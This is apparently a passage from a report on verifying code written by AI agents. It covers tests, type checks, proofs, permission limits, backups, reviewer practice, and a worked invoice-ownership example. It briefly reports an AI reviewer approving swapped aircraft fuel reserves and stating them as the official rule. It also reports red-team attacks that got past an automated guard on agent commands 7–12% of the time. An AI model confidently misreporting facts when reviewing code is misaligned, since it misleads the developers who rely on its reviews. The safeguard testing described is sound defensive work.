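*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) compared tests of this kind with AI reviewers that saw only the code. The tests caught all 15 planted bugs, but this was almost guaranteed because Zietsman designed the tests around those bugs. As a reviewer, Claude caught five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every attempt. It did worse on bugs that broke an industry convention, and never noticed that a program calculated interest rates by the wrong method for its market.

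In a third experiment, four AI reviewers missed a breach of a medical coding rule in every attempt. Claude also approved a program that had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and stated the swapped figures as the official rule. These experiments were small and used contrived bugs. In one experiment, the functions' descriptions had accidentally included the industry rules, and the AI reviewer compared the code with those rules until Zietsman removed them. Written rules can therefore be useful to AI reviewers as well as in tests.

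Tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for. An agent that writes both the code and the tests may put the same misunderstanding in each. Zietsman cites a study in which AI-generated tests concentrated on the kinds of mistakes that AI models make. Developers should at least write or check the tests for the rules that matter most, though this takes time and requires them to know those rules.

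A type checker confirms that each value in a program is of the right kind before the program runs. It would reject a program that passes a customer's name to a function that needs an invoice number, but it would accept one customer's invoice number in place of another's. Type checks take little effort once a project has them.

A formal proof goes much further by showing that a program has a stated property for every possible input, and a computer can check each step. For the billing task in *Looks Fine to Me*, the property might be that every approved refund lowers the member's total by the amount refunded. The faulty function ignored refunds, so no valid proof of that property could exist for it. But a proof covers only the stated property, and people still have to judge whether that property is the right one. Proofs let the reviewer read a short statement instead of a long program, but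 the reviewer has to read it carefully, since Kaufman's participants often accepted incorrect assertions, which are similar statements.

In Dong's study, a program compared the numbers in scientific reports with the files they came from. It flagged all 49 reports in which the numbers disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared everywhere. An AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25. A second kind of check is worth adding because the two kinds missed different kinds of errors.

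### Restricted permissions and reversible actions

A team can limit the damage an agent's commands could do instead of relying on someone to read each prompt. It can run the agent in a separate copy of the project, without real customer data or the passwords to live systems. Tools can also refuse some actions automatically. Anthropic's automated check, which stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks what the developer would lose.

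The check still makes mistakes. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. These attacks were harder than ordinary use, so the check may miss a smaller share in practice. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

Restrictions are inconvenient, since an agent without access to a database can't investigate a fault in it. They also don't protect against bad code that the agent writes where it is allowed to work.

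Making actions reversible reduces how much checking is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a $40 check paid for itself when a $5,000 defect had more than a 2% chance of occurring. If a backup reduces the loss to $200, the chance has to exceed 50%, so skimming such changes is sensible. But a backup can't undo a leak of private data, so changes that could cause one need checks before release.

### Practice without the agent

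Regular work without AI is the obvious remedy for lost skill, but little evidence shows how much or what kind developers need. The airline pilots described earlier still steered well with hardly any practice, but practice did not clearly help them diagnose faults.

If programming is similar, developers should spend the time more on diagnosis and review than on typing code they can probably still write. A team could give a developer an old change in which it later found a flaw, ask them to review it without AI, and then reveal the flaw. At half an hour a week, this would take 26 hours a year. It would also show whether the developer's catch rate was falling, although METR's difficulties suggest that some developers would resist it.

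*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) proposes that a reviewer should know the codebase well enough to reconstruct the main steps an agent took and recognise when one breaks the project's written rules. Failing to do so would suggest that the reviewer's understanding is slipping. Nobody has tested the proposal, but a simple version takes only a few minutes. Before approving a change, the developer explains from memory how a request reaches the new code and what decides whether the request may proceed.

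### The remedies applied to the invoice function

A two-line test based on the ownership rule exposes the flaw in `get_invoice`:

```
def test_other_customers_invoice():
    log_in(bob)
    assert get_invoice(alices_number) is None
```

The test logs in as Bob, requests Alice's invoice and checks that nothing is returned. The faulty function returns the invoice, so the test fails. It passes once the developer adds `owner=current_user`. The table shows how the other remedies apply to the same function.

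| Remedy | Would it expose the missing check? |
|---|---|
| New or outside reviewer | Only if they know or ask who owns an invoice |
| Planted defects | Perhaps, if some of them are missing permission checks |
| Writing down requirements before reading | Only if the developer thinks of ownership |
| The agent's check of its own code | Unlikely without a written ownership rule |
| AI review of each route in turn | Often, since this method found 19 of 30 similar flaws |
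| Ordinary tests and type checks | No |
| Formal proof | Yes, if the stated property mentions the owner |
| Limits on the agent's commands | No, because the agent does nothing forbidden |
| Practice without the agent | Perhaps, if it includes access control |

Most of these remedies require somebody to think about ownership, which neither the developer nor the agent did. Duarte and colleagues describe a more general test that avoids this requirement, using tools that send the same requests to a running application from different accounts and compare the responses. Such a tool would detect that Bob and Alice can both open invoice 1041 even if nobody had thought about invoices. It would also flag price lists, which every customer may see, so someone has to list the exceptions. The applications in their study had a median of 220 routes, so the list could be long. Some code scanners check for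 missing ownership checks, but *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) notes that they are precise only when their assumptions about how the application handles its data are correct.

The team could also make the check hard to leave out. If `invoices.find` required an owner, the agent's version would stop with an error the first time it ran, and a type checker would reject it before then. The agent could still supply the wrong owner, for example by looking up whose invoice it is and passing that name.

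A rule in the database can also cover that case. Some databases can restrict each customer's session to that customer's own rows, whatever the program requests. The flaw in `get_invoice` would remain, and a reviewer might never notice it, but Bob would get an empty page. Somebody has to set up the rule for every table that holds private data, and staff who need to see all invoices need a separate route with its own permission check.
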